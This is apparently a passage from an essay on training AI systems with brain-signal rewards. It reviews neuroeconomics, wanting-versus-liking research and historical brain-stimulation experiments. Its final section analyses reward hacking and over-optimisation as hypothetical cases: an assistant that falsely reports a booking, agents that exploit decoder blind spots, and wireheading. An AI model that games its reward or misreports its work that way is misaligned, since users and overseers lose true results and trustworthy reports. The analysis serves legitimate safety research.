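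Their model is linear, and they have not tested it on real recordings. It also describes learning a task, not learning what someone wants. In it, the labels are noisy but correct on average, so the task can always be learned from enough of them. If people's ratings are consistently wrong in one direction, more ratings will not help, and brain data might still be worth a high price under the other half of Mineault's criterion.

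### When people have a reason to misreport

People sometimes act in ways that hide what they want because they gain by hiding it. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a guard, and each will pay according to how much they say the guard is worth to them. Everyone benefits from the guard, so each resident is tempted to understate its value. If enough of them do, the building won't hire a guard, even though they would all have been glad to pay for one.

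Economic theory shows that no set of rules for group decisions based only on people's reports can always meet four conditions together: lead to the best decision for the group, make honesty each person's best strategy whatever the others do, cover the cost from the members' payments, and leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009) showed that rules that also use a brain signal can meet all four.

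Ten people each completed 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In each round, they joined a group of 5 to 25 members and saw how much a shared good was worth to them, either a low value of up to $2 or a high value of $8 to $10. The good cost $5 per member, and the group got it if the members' reported values added up to more than the total cost. A classifier predicted from the fMRI recording whether the participant had seen a low or a high value. The prediction did not affect whether the group got the good, but participants paid a higher tax if their report differed from it.

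Participants with high values reported them truthfully in 99.5 per cent of cases, and those with low values in 96.5 per cent. The groups obtained 93 per cent of the benefit they could have had if everyone's values had been known from the start. According to the theory, the best rules without a brain signal would have achieved 23 per cent.

This is impressive, but the classifier was right only 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have been no better than guessing. Even if its true accuracy was 56 per cent, it provided only about 0.01 bits of information per round. The reports were about 98 per cent accurate, so the recordings added almost nothing to them. The scanner made a difference because the participants expected it to catch lies. The researchers had told them that the classifier had been 60 per cent accurate in an earlier experiment, and the participants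 guessed 64 per cent. For people with high values, honesty was the better choice only if the accuracy was above 55 per cent.

The experiment therefore shows that a weak brain signal can make behaviour more informative, but not that the signal contains information that behaviour lacks. Some of the honesty may also have had other causes, because the 23 per cent figure is a theoretical benchmark and no group played under the same rules without a scanner.

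People who rate AI outputs can have reasons to misreport too. Someone paid per answer may click quickly without reading. An employer could fine annotators whose ratings differ from a decoder's prediction, but a decoder with 56 per cent accuracy would contradict an honest annotator 44 per cent of the time. The rules that Krajbich et al. used could also work with any other measure that predicts a person's true answer better than chance, even if it doesn't come from the brain. Annotation companies can already check for carelessness by mixing in questions with known answers.

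The values in the experiment were also sums of money that participants had just read on a screen, and the value of real public goods may be harder to decode. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes an fMRI experiment on environmental proposals that found no clear correlation between the values people stated and activity in the brain's valuation areas. This may be because people arrive at such values in different ways, so a group average hides any pattern in individual brains. If so, a decoder would have to be trained separately for each person, on questions for which nobody knows that person's true answer.

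### Predicting choices and markets

Brain signals might also help when there is no behaviour to observe. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded people's brain responses to items while they were not making choices, then used the recordings to predict what they would choose. The predictions worked for items and groups of people that the models had not been fitted to. This is good evidence that the brain responds to value even when nobody asks for a decision. But the experiment tested its predictions against choices, so it could not have found anything that choices do not reveal. Where people can be asked what they would choose, a recording has to predict their choices better than their answers do to be useful.

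Research on forecasting market outcomes comes closer to the fair test, because it compares how well brain activity and behaviour predict a separate outcome. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted each participant's own decisions. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals on the internet weeks later, but medial prefrontal activity and the participants' decisions did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment.

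In *Brain Activity Forecasts Video Engagement in an Internet Attention Market*, Tong and colleagues (2020) found something similar with online videos. Brain activity in the first few seconds of a video helped to forecast how often and for how long people watched it on YouTube, beyond what conventional measures could forecast. Videos did better if they had raised early activity in the nucleus accumbens and lowered it in the anterior insula, a region associated with unpleasant arousal.

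Other groups had reported such effects earlier. *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2012) found that activity in teenagers' ventral striatum while they listened to little-known songs correlated with later sales, although their ratings of the songs did not. *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (Falk, Berkman and Lieberman, 2012) ranked three anti-smoking campaigns by activity in smokers' medial prefrontal cortex. This ranking matched the order of the campaigns by calls to a quitline, while the smokers' own ranking did not. But with only three campaigns, a random ranking would be right one time in six, and medial prefrontal activity did not forecast the market in the crowdfunding experiments.

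The precision of these forecasts depends on how many projects, songs or videos a study covers, and the crowdfunding and video experiments covered a few dozen at most. When researchers can choose among several brain regions and outcomes, some correlations will arise by chance. The replication by Genevsky and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation for their result, though it came from the same team. A stronger test would fix the brain region and forecasting formula in advance and apply them to a few hundred new items.

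If brain activity does forecast a market better than people's choices, the reason may be that a choice combines several components, some more widely shared than others, as Knutson's group suggests. Many people may feel the same excitement about a film project, but whether they pay for it also depends on their budget, their taste and what they funded last week. The early response in the nucleus accumbens may reflect mostly the shared component, which would make it a better predictor of what strangers will do.

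If this account is right, the result is less encouraging for neural feedback. A signal can predict other people's behavior well because it leaves out what is particular to the person in the scanner, and an assistant that serves one person needs those particulars. The signal might be valuable for a system meant to please a large audience, but video views and funding totals measure what attracts people, and they might not want more of it if they thought about it.

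### Telling values from mistakes

In principle, the strongest case for brain data is that behaviour may be unable to reveal people's values even if an observer has unlimited amounts of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a result of this kind in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They write a person's behaviour as

π = p(R)

The *reward function* R represents what the person values. The *planner* p is the process that turns those values into actions, including any biases and lapses. The policy π describes what the person does in every situation. An observer can see π but has to infer both p and R.

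Take someone who eats cake every evening. A friend might explain that she wants to lose weight but has little willpower after dinner. Other explanations fit equally well:

- She is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, always does the worst thing by her own standards, and hates cake.
- She has no values at all, and her planner produces cake-eating regardless.

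These explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation, so observing more of what she does cannot show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The friend's explanation is probably more complicated, since it also has to specify a particular weakness of will. To reach it, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, for example that people's regrets are usually evidence of what they value. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

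Despite this result, people infer each other's values every day because they share many such assumptions. An AI system trained on behaviour also has to get such assumptions from somewhere. Ordinary RLHF makes the simple assumption that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one, with random errors.

Brain recordings cannot replace these assumptions by themselves. If π is extended to include brain activity as well as actions, the same three constructions still work. A planner that ignores values can produce the recorded brain activity just as it produces the cake-eating. Someone has to decide that activity in a certain region represents value, or that a certain wave represents a mistake, because neither recordings nor behaviour can establish this.

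Recordings can make some assumptions more useful. Suppose someone means to choose the left-hand answer, presses the right-hand button, and shows an error-related negativity a tenth of a second later. An observer who assumes that this signal means the person departed from their own goal can infer that they wanted the left-hand answer. The assumption is well supported for simple tasks in which researchers know what the person was trying to do, but in those tasks an undo button would reveal most of the same mistakes.

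Brain data might add more where people do not notice their mistakes or cannot explain their judgements. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) points out that ordinary training data contains the results of human thinking but not the processes behind them. Recording those processes could help distinguish the woman who enjoys her cake from the one who gives in to it, if the two differ recognisably. Researchers would first have to find people whose values they already knew, which would again require the assumption about regret or a similar one. There is little evidence so far on such judgements. An attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data.

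### Cheaper sources of the same information

Comparing a brain recording with a single yes-or-no button unfairly favours the recording, because behaviour can convey much more than one bit. A ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits. People use such scales inconsistently, so the real figure is lower, but even one reliable bit would be more than three times what the 0.29-bit decoder provides. Every button press also provides a response time, which gives some indication of how strong a preference is, since people usually take longer when two options appeal to them almost equally.

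Stated reasons are more informative than choices or ratings. At 39 bits a second, a person can convey nearly 400 bits in ten seconds of speech. Most of those bits will have nothing to do with the preference, but a short remark such as "there should be seven ice cubes" identifies the fault, which no current satisfaction decoder can do. People's reasons can be wrong, and they sometimes invent explanations for choices they made on other grounds, but a designer can read a stated reason and ask about it.

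Gaze and facial expression, which cameras can record, are closer substitutes for brain signals because people produce them without trying. Donoso suggests measuring eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity alongside brain activity, as signs of surprise, stress, attention or effort. These measures could also replace brain recordings, and until an experiment includes them in the comparison, nobody can know whether an improvement required recording the brain. *Cognitive Dark Matter* recommends collecting new kinds of behavioural data that trace how people reach their answers, as well as paired brain and behavioural recordings. Researchers have already made vision models more robust by having people judge which pictures are most alike or click on the parts of a picture that identify an object.

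When someone cannot speak or move, and so can give no ratings, reasons or button presses, almost all the uncertainty about what they want remains, and 0.29 bits could be a real help. This is the clearest case of brain signals adding information that behaviour cannot reveal. It covers fewer people than it might seem to, because many people with advanced ALS can still move their eyes and use an eye tracker to choose words or answer questions.

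For people who cannot control their eyes either, a brain-computer interface can be passive or active. A passive one estimates whether they like what the AI system has produced. An active one lets them answer on purpose, by spelling or by producing one pattern of brain activity for "yes" and another for "no". The active kind will often be the better choice for people who can use it. At 1.3 bits a second, the best reported rate for free spelling with ordinary EEG, someone could convey 36 bits in the 28 seconds that a trial took in the image experiment. They could also correct a misunderstanding, which a passive interface does not allow.

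Passive decoding is then mainly useful for people who cannot learn to control an active interface or who tire of it quickly. A decoder is also hardest to calibrate for these people, because they cannot provide the ratings it has to learn from. Engineers would have to use a decoder trained on other people, and would have little way to check whether it worked.

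## Is a brain's reward response the same as what the person intends?

An AI system trained on even a perfect recording of a person's reward response could learn to do things the person does not want. People can feel strongly drawn to something and even enjoy it while thinking they would be better off without it.

Take a woman who picks up her phone at eleven in the evening to answer a message and is still scrolling through short videos at half past twelve. She had planned to be asleep by half past eleven, and tomorrow she will wish she had put the phone down. A reward based on her brain activity might track any of four things:

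- *surprise*, the gap between what she expected and what appeared, which includes the dopamine prediction errors described earlier
- *wanting*, the pull she feels towards the next video
- *liking*, the pleasure a video gives her while she watches it
- *considered approval*, her judgement of the feed once she knows the consequences and has had time to think

| Signal | What it would look like at half past twelve | What a feed rewarded for it would learn |
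|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Strong for anything unexpected, delightful or horrible | To keep changing the subject |
| Wanting | Strong just before each swipe | To make the next swipe hard to resist |
| Liking | Moderate for a few videos, slight for the rest | To find videos she enjoys, at any hour |
| Considered approval | Negative for the past hour | To let her answer the message and stop |

Only a person's considered approval matches intent as defined here. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* uses a similar idea from philosophy, that people endorse a desire if they keep it because they believe what they desire is valuable. The woman wants another video but doesn't believe it is valuable.

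### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, the University of Michigan psychologist Kent Berridge believed, like most neuroscientists, that dopamine causes pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), he describes how experiments with rats changed his mind. His group needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard the rats worked for food, so it used their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do.

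*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments on dopamine in rats. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum never ate or drank on their own, yet they still licked their lips normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more signs of liking it.

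Later studies of people have found much the same. Drugs that block dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not of how much they like it. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients crave far more medication than their doctors prescribed, though they do not like it more than other patients do.

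Brain stimulation can even make an animal want something painful. Rats that touch an electrified rod once or twice normally avoid it afterward. But when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, each time a rat encountered the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time. If people respond to videos in the same way, a feed in which half the videos are good could attract them more strongly than one in which all of them are. A system rewarded for users' wanting could then get more reward by keeping the bad videos.

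Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, questions whether the brain separates wanting from liking so sharply, and calls the dissociation "apparent". In his theory, genes specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets it. But he accepts that learned cues can draw animals towards rewards and contribute to addiction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the brain produces wanting and liking, and the woman's urge to swipe could outlast her enjoyment on either view.

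Wanting may also be easier to record than liking, which matters for neural feedback. Berridge describes the circuitry for wanting as large and robust. Liking depends on a few small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, he estimates, a cubic centimetre in a person. Several lie deep in the brain, beyond the reach of a headband. A decoder trained on "reward activity" in general could therefore easily end up measuring mostly wanting.

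### Electrodes in animals

The classic demonstration that an animal will work for direct stimulation of its own brain is Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. A rat could press a lever to send a brief pulse of current into its brain, and received no other reward for pressing. According to the revision site SimpleStudy, rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding when the current was on and 6 to 21 per cent when it was off.

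Later experiments produced far higher rates. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats that got no current pressed a pedal about five times an hour or less once they had explored the box. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. The highest rate, 7,000 an hour, came from a site in the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

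To test whether the animals were seeking the current or merely repeating a movement in a cramped box, Olds had rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day but only 12 on the fourth, so they had learned where the pedal was and were heading for it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured to reach food. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* relays an unpublished story about macaques that gripped the control so tightly that the experimenter could not pull it away.

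All of these measures show how much an animal wants the current, but not whether the animal enjoys it. Berridge thinks the electrodes may not have caused much pleasure. He points out that when researchers switched on the same electrodes without making the rats work for the current, the rats often started to eat, drink or mate, as if the current had created an appetite instead of satisfying one.

The electrode's location also determined whether the rats ever had enough. Rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when given one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when given a whole day. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. If a brain-based reward tracked activity that never declines with repetition, it would not train the feed to let the woman stop.

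### Electrodes in people

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, ran similar experiments on patients. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, discuss one that his group published in 1963. The group implanted electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and labelled them "rewarding" or "aversive". The man could activate them with a lever and a button while the researchers changed which electrode each one controlled. The published article described him as "clearly nonnormal" and never stated that he had consented or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto classify the experiment as mind control because the researchers intentionally used stimulation to change his behaviour and reported no consent.

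The best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. In 1972 Heath used brain stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. B-19 reportedly stimulated himself about 1,500 times in one three-hour session. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan wrote that he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria, and that they had to disconnect him "despite his vigorous protests".

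If that description is accurate, B-19 felt both pleasure and a strong urge to continue, which would count against the idea that such electrodes produce only wanting. But the description comes from the researchers who ran the experiment and wanted it to succeed, and their patient depended on them for treatment. Heath filmed some of his patients, but *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, in Scientific American, reports that Tulane did not let the article's writer see the films when he asked in 2005. Contemporary coverage doesn't help much either, because nearly all of it praised the program for almost 20 years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000).

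A case from ordinary medical treatment reveals more about approval. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite episodes of a racing heart and neurological symptoms brought on by the strongest stimulation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the paper's account at length.

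She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her requests for a limit are the closest thing in these reports to considered disapproval, and they conflicted with what she did for most of the day. A system rewarded for activity in the stimulated circuit would have received high reward on those days.

One patient cannot show how often this happens, and she may not have demanded the device purely out of compulsion, since it was meant to relieve her pain. Electrodes also stimulate a brain circuit much more strongly than a video or a chatbot's answer would. Still, the case shows that a reward response can be strong enough to control someone's behaviour even while they are asking for help to stop.

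### Self-control and the value signal

Supporters of neural feedback could reply that a decoder should read the vmPFC's value signal, which combines many considerations, rather than a crude pleasure circuit. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) tested what that signal contains by scanning people who said they were on a diet. Participants rated foods separately for taste and healthiness, then chose between each food and a neutral alternative.

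In all the dieters, activity in the vmPFC followed the value that their choices placed on the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in dieters who usually turned down tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in those who usually gave in. When people resisted, the *dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes, was more active and appeared to adjust the signal in the vmPFC.

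The dieters who gave in and those who didn't had all said they wanted to lose weight. The vmPFC signal followed what people were about to choose, even when that went against their own plan, so a decoder reading it would probably have scored a chocolate bar highly for the dieters who gave in. For someone still watching videos at half past twelve, the decoder would probably favour another video, a choice the person's swipe reveals without any brain recording.

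### Why immediate reactions mislead on long tasks

A reward recorded during a task leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Suppose the woman's reaction averages 0.4 on some scale of liking over the best 20 videos of the evening, and 0.1 over a session of 120. The rewards add up to 8 for the short session and 12 for the long one, so the feed learns to keep her watching. If the lost sleep makes her worse off by 10 on the same scale, the long session is worth only 2, but the recorded reward omits this loss because she isn't wearing the EEG cap when she falls asleep at her desk.

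Using the average reaction instead of the sum would favour the short session, but it would also favour stopping after the single best video and penalise any useful task with a dull middle. Neither calculation accounts for what the person gives up by watching.

The brain's own rewards are also early stand-ins for later outcomes. According to Asterisk, rewards for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and social contact. These rewards were useful to our ancestors, but they did not evolve to fit one person's plans, such as a woman's plan to be asleep by half past eleven.

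Immediate reactions can also be negative when an AI system has done exactly what it should. Suppose a baker shows a chatbot her plan for a second shop, and it tells her that she will run out of money by March. She expected encouragement, so the answer surprises and displeases her. If the figures are right, she may later find the answer very useful. Similarly, a student may dislike a tutor that makes him work through a proof, even though the work helps him in the exam. A system rewarded for people's reactions in the first few seconds would learn to praise the baker's plan and give the student the answer.

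Researchers could wait and record the baker's reaction in March, but by then she may have read hundreds of other answers, and the recording would not show which of them had helped. They could also ask her to imagine running out of money before they record her response. This might work to some extent, since Berridge notes that vivid imagery can trigger wanting in people without any physical cue. But her response would depend on how likely she thought the problem was, and she came to the chatbot because she did not know. A decoder cannot recover information she does not have, so however well it works, people can still approve of an answer because it has misled them.

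Ratings given straight after an answer have this problem too, although people can put off a rating until they have checked the figures.

### The case for reading several signals

Ratings also reflect more than considered approval. People give a good score to be polite, click on anything when they are tired, and press "like" on impulse. Berridge cites evidence that paying attention to a pleasure can weaken it, so asking people to rate it may change what they feel.

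Self-reports can also miss wanting altogether. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and often insisted that both were placebo and that they were pressing both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their presses revealed this preference without a brain recording, but the experiment shows that people may not know what is attracting them.

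Several brain signals together might distinguish such a pull from pleasure. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates wanting with anticipating a reward and liking with evaluating the outcome, so timing is one way to separate them. If the woman's brain responds strongly before each swipe and weakly once the video starts, 50 times in a row, the feed is probably attracting her more than it pleases her. A designer could treat that pattern as a reason to ask whether she wants to stop.

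Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, made the earlier suggestion that a recording could score several reactions at once. His theory of the brain gives some reason to expect that there are separate signals for different reactions. According to the Asterisk essay, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly innate part that steers the learning. Circuits he calls "Thought Assessors" learn to predict how the innate part will respond to a thought. One predicts how rewarding the thought is overall, while others predict reactions such as crying, goosebumps or running away. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

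The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Some of the supporting evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that respond to different aspects of the fly's state and surroundings.

Adding more signals would not be enough if they all described only the woman's reaction in the moment. She might watch a funny video on a free Sunday afternoon and an equally funny one at 12:30 a.m. on a work night. Her surprise, wanting and liking could be identical both times, even though she approves of watching the first and regrets watching the second. A formula that uses only those three signals would then give both videos the same score. To tell them apart, the decoder would also need to pick up something like her awareness that she should be asleep.

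A decoder could look for the person's intention in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which was more active when dieters resisted temptation. But if that activity mainly accompanies successful resistance, it may be just as low in someone who has given in as in someone who has no wish to resist. The decoder would then miss the woman's regret on the nights she gave in.

### How to test for considered approval

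Overall accuracy cannot show whether a decoder tracks considered approval or only liking, because people usually approve of what they like. If liking and approval agree in 80 cases out of 100, a decoder that measures only liking will be right about approval in those 80 and wrong in the other 20. A study would need to collect many cases where the two conflict and report the decoder's accuracy on them separately.

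| | Approves a week later | Disapproves a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant at the time | A film she had planned to watch | Scrolling past her bedtime |
| Unpleasant at the time | Accurate criticism of her business plan | Criticism based on a wrong figure |

The fair test proposed earlier, which compares predictions of a later verdict with and without the EEG, could be adapted to such cases. During the recording, researchers would also ask participants how much they wanted to continue and how much they were enjoying themselves. Participants would see a record of their sleep before judging the feed. Someone with no stake in the system should collect the verdicts, so that participants are less likely to give polite answers, and ask again a week later to check whether the verdicts are stable. Some participants should also see similar videos at good and bad times, so that the decoder cannot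 succeed just by recognising the kind of video.

With 200 conflicting cases from new people, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant, guessing would average 50 per cent accuracy, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 60 per cent would therefore be fairly good evidence that the decoder detects more than pleasure, although several cases from one person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. The predictor without the EEG should be given the participants' answers and the time of night, because the time alone might be enough to predict most of the scrolling cases.

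The results should also distinguish between what participants knew during the recording and what they learned later. The woman with the phone already knows that she should be asleep, so her brain may contain some sign of that knowledge. The baker does not know whether the chatbot's warning is correct. A decoder could pass the test on cases like the woman's and fail on cases like the baker's. It might then help people with habits they want to break, but a system that gives advice would still need to learn from how the advice turned out.

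## How could an AI raise a brain-based reward without doing what the person wants?

Even with an excellent decoder, a brain-based reward depends on events in a person's head and in the recording equipment, and only indirectly on whether the AI system did its job. Suppose a woman wearing an EEG headset asks a travel assistant to book her a flight to Lisbon on Friday. The assistant reports that it has booked the flight, she notices nothing wrong, and the decoder puts the probability of an error at 0.1. With the formula 1 − 2p, the assistant earns 0.8. The reward could go wrong at any link in the chain that produced it:

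| Link | What should happen | How the reward can be high without a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output | The assistant books the flight and says so | The booking fails and the assistant says it worked |
| The person's beliefs and state | She correctly believes she has a ticket | She believes it falsely, or has stopped caring about the trip |
| Brain activity | Her brain produces no error response | Something else in the message drives the activity that earns reward |
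| Sensor | The headset records her EEG | The headset picks up something other than brain activity |
| Decoder | It finds no error response and reports a low p | It misses an error response that is there |
| Stored reward | The computer saves 0.8 | A program changes the number |

The ticket affects the reward only through what she sees and believes while the headset is recording. A rating button has a shorter chain, in which she forms a belief, decides on a rating and presses the button. Deciding lets her refuse to approve of something that merely excites her, and the brain-based reward has no such step.

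An electrode in her brain would change her brain activity directly, so the earlier steps in the chain would no longer matter. This would be wireheading in both senses, because the stimulated circuit is hers and also part of the machine's reward channel. Laboratories already have equipment that lets an algorithm act directly on a brain. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined EEG with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates the brain through the skull with magnetic pulses, in a loop that uses reinforcement learning. A travel assistant has no such equipment, so it would have to act through words, pictures and sounds, or through whatever access it has to the computer.

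### Errors the decoder misses

In the earlier example of a noisy decoder, action A was wrong 10 per cent of the time and earned −0.26, while action B was wrong 30 per cent of the time and earned −0.38. The ranking was right because the decoder flagged 80 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of correct actions in both cases. Now add action C, which is also wrong 30 per cent of the time, but in a way that the decoder flags only 20 per cent of the time. It earns

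−(0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20) = −0.20

C therefore earns more than A, although it goes wrong three times as often. It earns as much as an action that is never wrong, because the decoder flags C's errors no more often than its correct moves. Longer training makes this worse, because with more attempts the agent estimates the two averages more precisely and becomes more certain to choose C.

A robot arm might behave like C if it drifted off course so slowly that no single moment startled the viewer. Xu and colleagues' maze decoder detected some kinds of error more often than others, but the difference was too small to reverse a ranking like the one between A and B. An agent that searches widely enough may find a larger difference. If one behaviour in a thousand resembles C, an agent that tries ten has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and an agent that tries a thousand has about a 63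 per cent chance.

Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Researchers who train language models call this *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

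One of their methods was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. To see what it implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. Keeping the best of about 6 answers gives a gold score of 0.8. The score peaks at 1.25 with the best of about 1,400, and falls back to 0.8 with the best of about 24 million. A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would see steady progress throughout.

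Random noise in the score would not by itself produce this fall. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then

E[true | measured] = measured × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the measured score is real. The true score rises more slowly than the measured one but never turns down, which is the situation with actions A and B. Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves need another explanation, such as noise of a different shape or a score that goes wrong in systematic ways. Action C is an example of the systematic kind.

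More data and larger reward models raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks, but the brain datasets described earlier are not much larger than this. The image experiment collected 1,300 ratings from its ten participants before exclusions, and the film-review experiment used 3,640 comparisons.

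How much would more data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is on average at most σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. That limit is 3.7σ for a thousand answers and only 5.3σ for a million. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so they show that the true gain is limited to

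σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)})

Here K is how far training may move the model, measured as KL divergence, and s is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K grows faster than the logarithm of the amount of data, training risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this form fitted the results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent. If s is 1, using 100 times as many comparisons as the film-review experiment's 3,640 would raise the data limit by only 23 per cent.

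The proof of the data limit depends on how many answers the dataset covers, not on how precisely it scores each one, so in this model perfect brain readings of the same answers would not raise the limit. But the model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about another's. Real answers resemble each other, so a precise signal might help more in practice.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also helps, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). For a brain-based reward, every round would require new recordings. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems over-optimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often reached higher measured reward but lower true reward. It also cites Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the trained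 model made little difference, and another result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

None of the neural feedback experiments described earlier measured such a curve. The closest result comes from the Korea University arm. Its success rate rose and then fell as the brain signal's weight increased, but the averages are too uncertain to show whether the arm was exploiting a weakness in the decoder.

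Feedback from button presses has the same problem, because people don't press for errors they miss, and a reward model trained on the presses can have blind spots. But neural feedback may use two trained models in a row, a decoder and then a reward model, and each can add errors that the other does not have. The agent can exploit either model without access to the brain recordings, because it already learns from its rewards which mistakes go unpenalized. Access to the decoder's output at every moment would help it find those mistakes faster.

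### Stimuli that excite the brain

A picture or sound can strongly activate part of the brain whatever the person thinks of it. *The Automatic Neuroscientist* (Lorenz, Monti and colleagues, 2015) showed that software could analyse fMRI recordings while a person was still in the scanner and choose the next sights or sounds to bring about a target brain state.

Ten years later, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues did something similar with reinforcement learning in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms* (2025). Ten people each lay in a scanner and repeatedly watched a flickering checkerboard for 5 seconds, then rested for 11 seconds. An agent chose the checkerboard's contrast and flicker rate. Its reward was the response of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each person did two runs of 35 trials, and each run took a little over nine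 minutes.

The agent settled on the maximum contrast in all 20 runs, as neuroscientists would expect, because V1 responds more strongly to higher contrast. The flicker rate ended at the lowest or highest setting in 19 of the 20 runs, but for several people the two runs ended at opposite extremes. The study's reported average of about 18 flickers a second therefore probably describes few of the runs.

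The agent did what the researchers had asked, so this was not reward hacking. But if they had used V1 activity to measure how much people liked a picture, the agent would have learned to show everyone a glaring checkerboard. Even a decoder meant to measure approval could score vivid images slightly higher if it relied partly on visual activity, and training would tend to push the agent toward those images.

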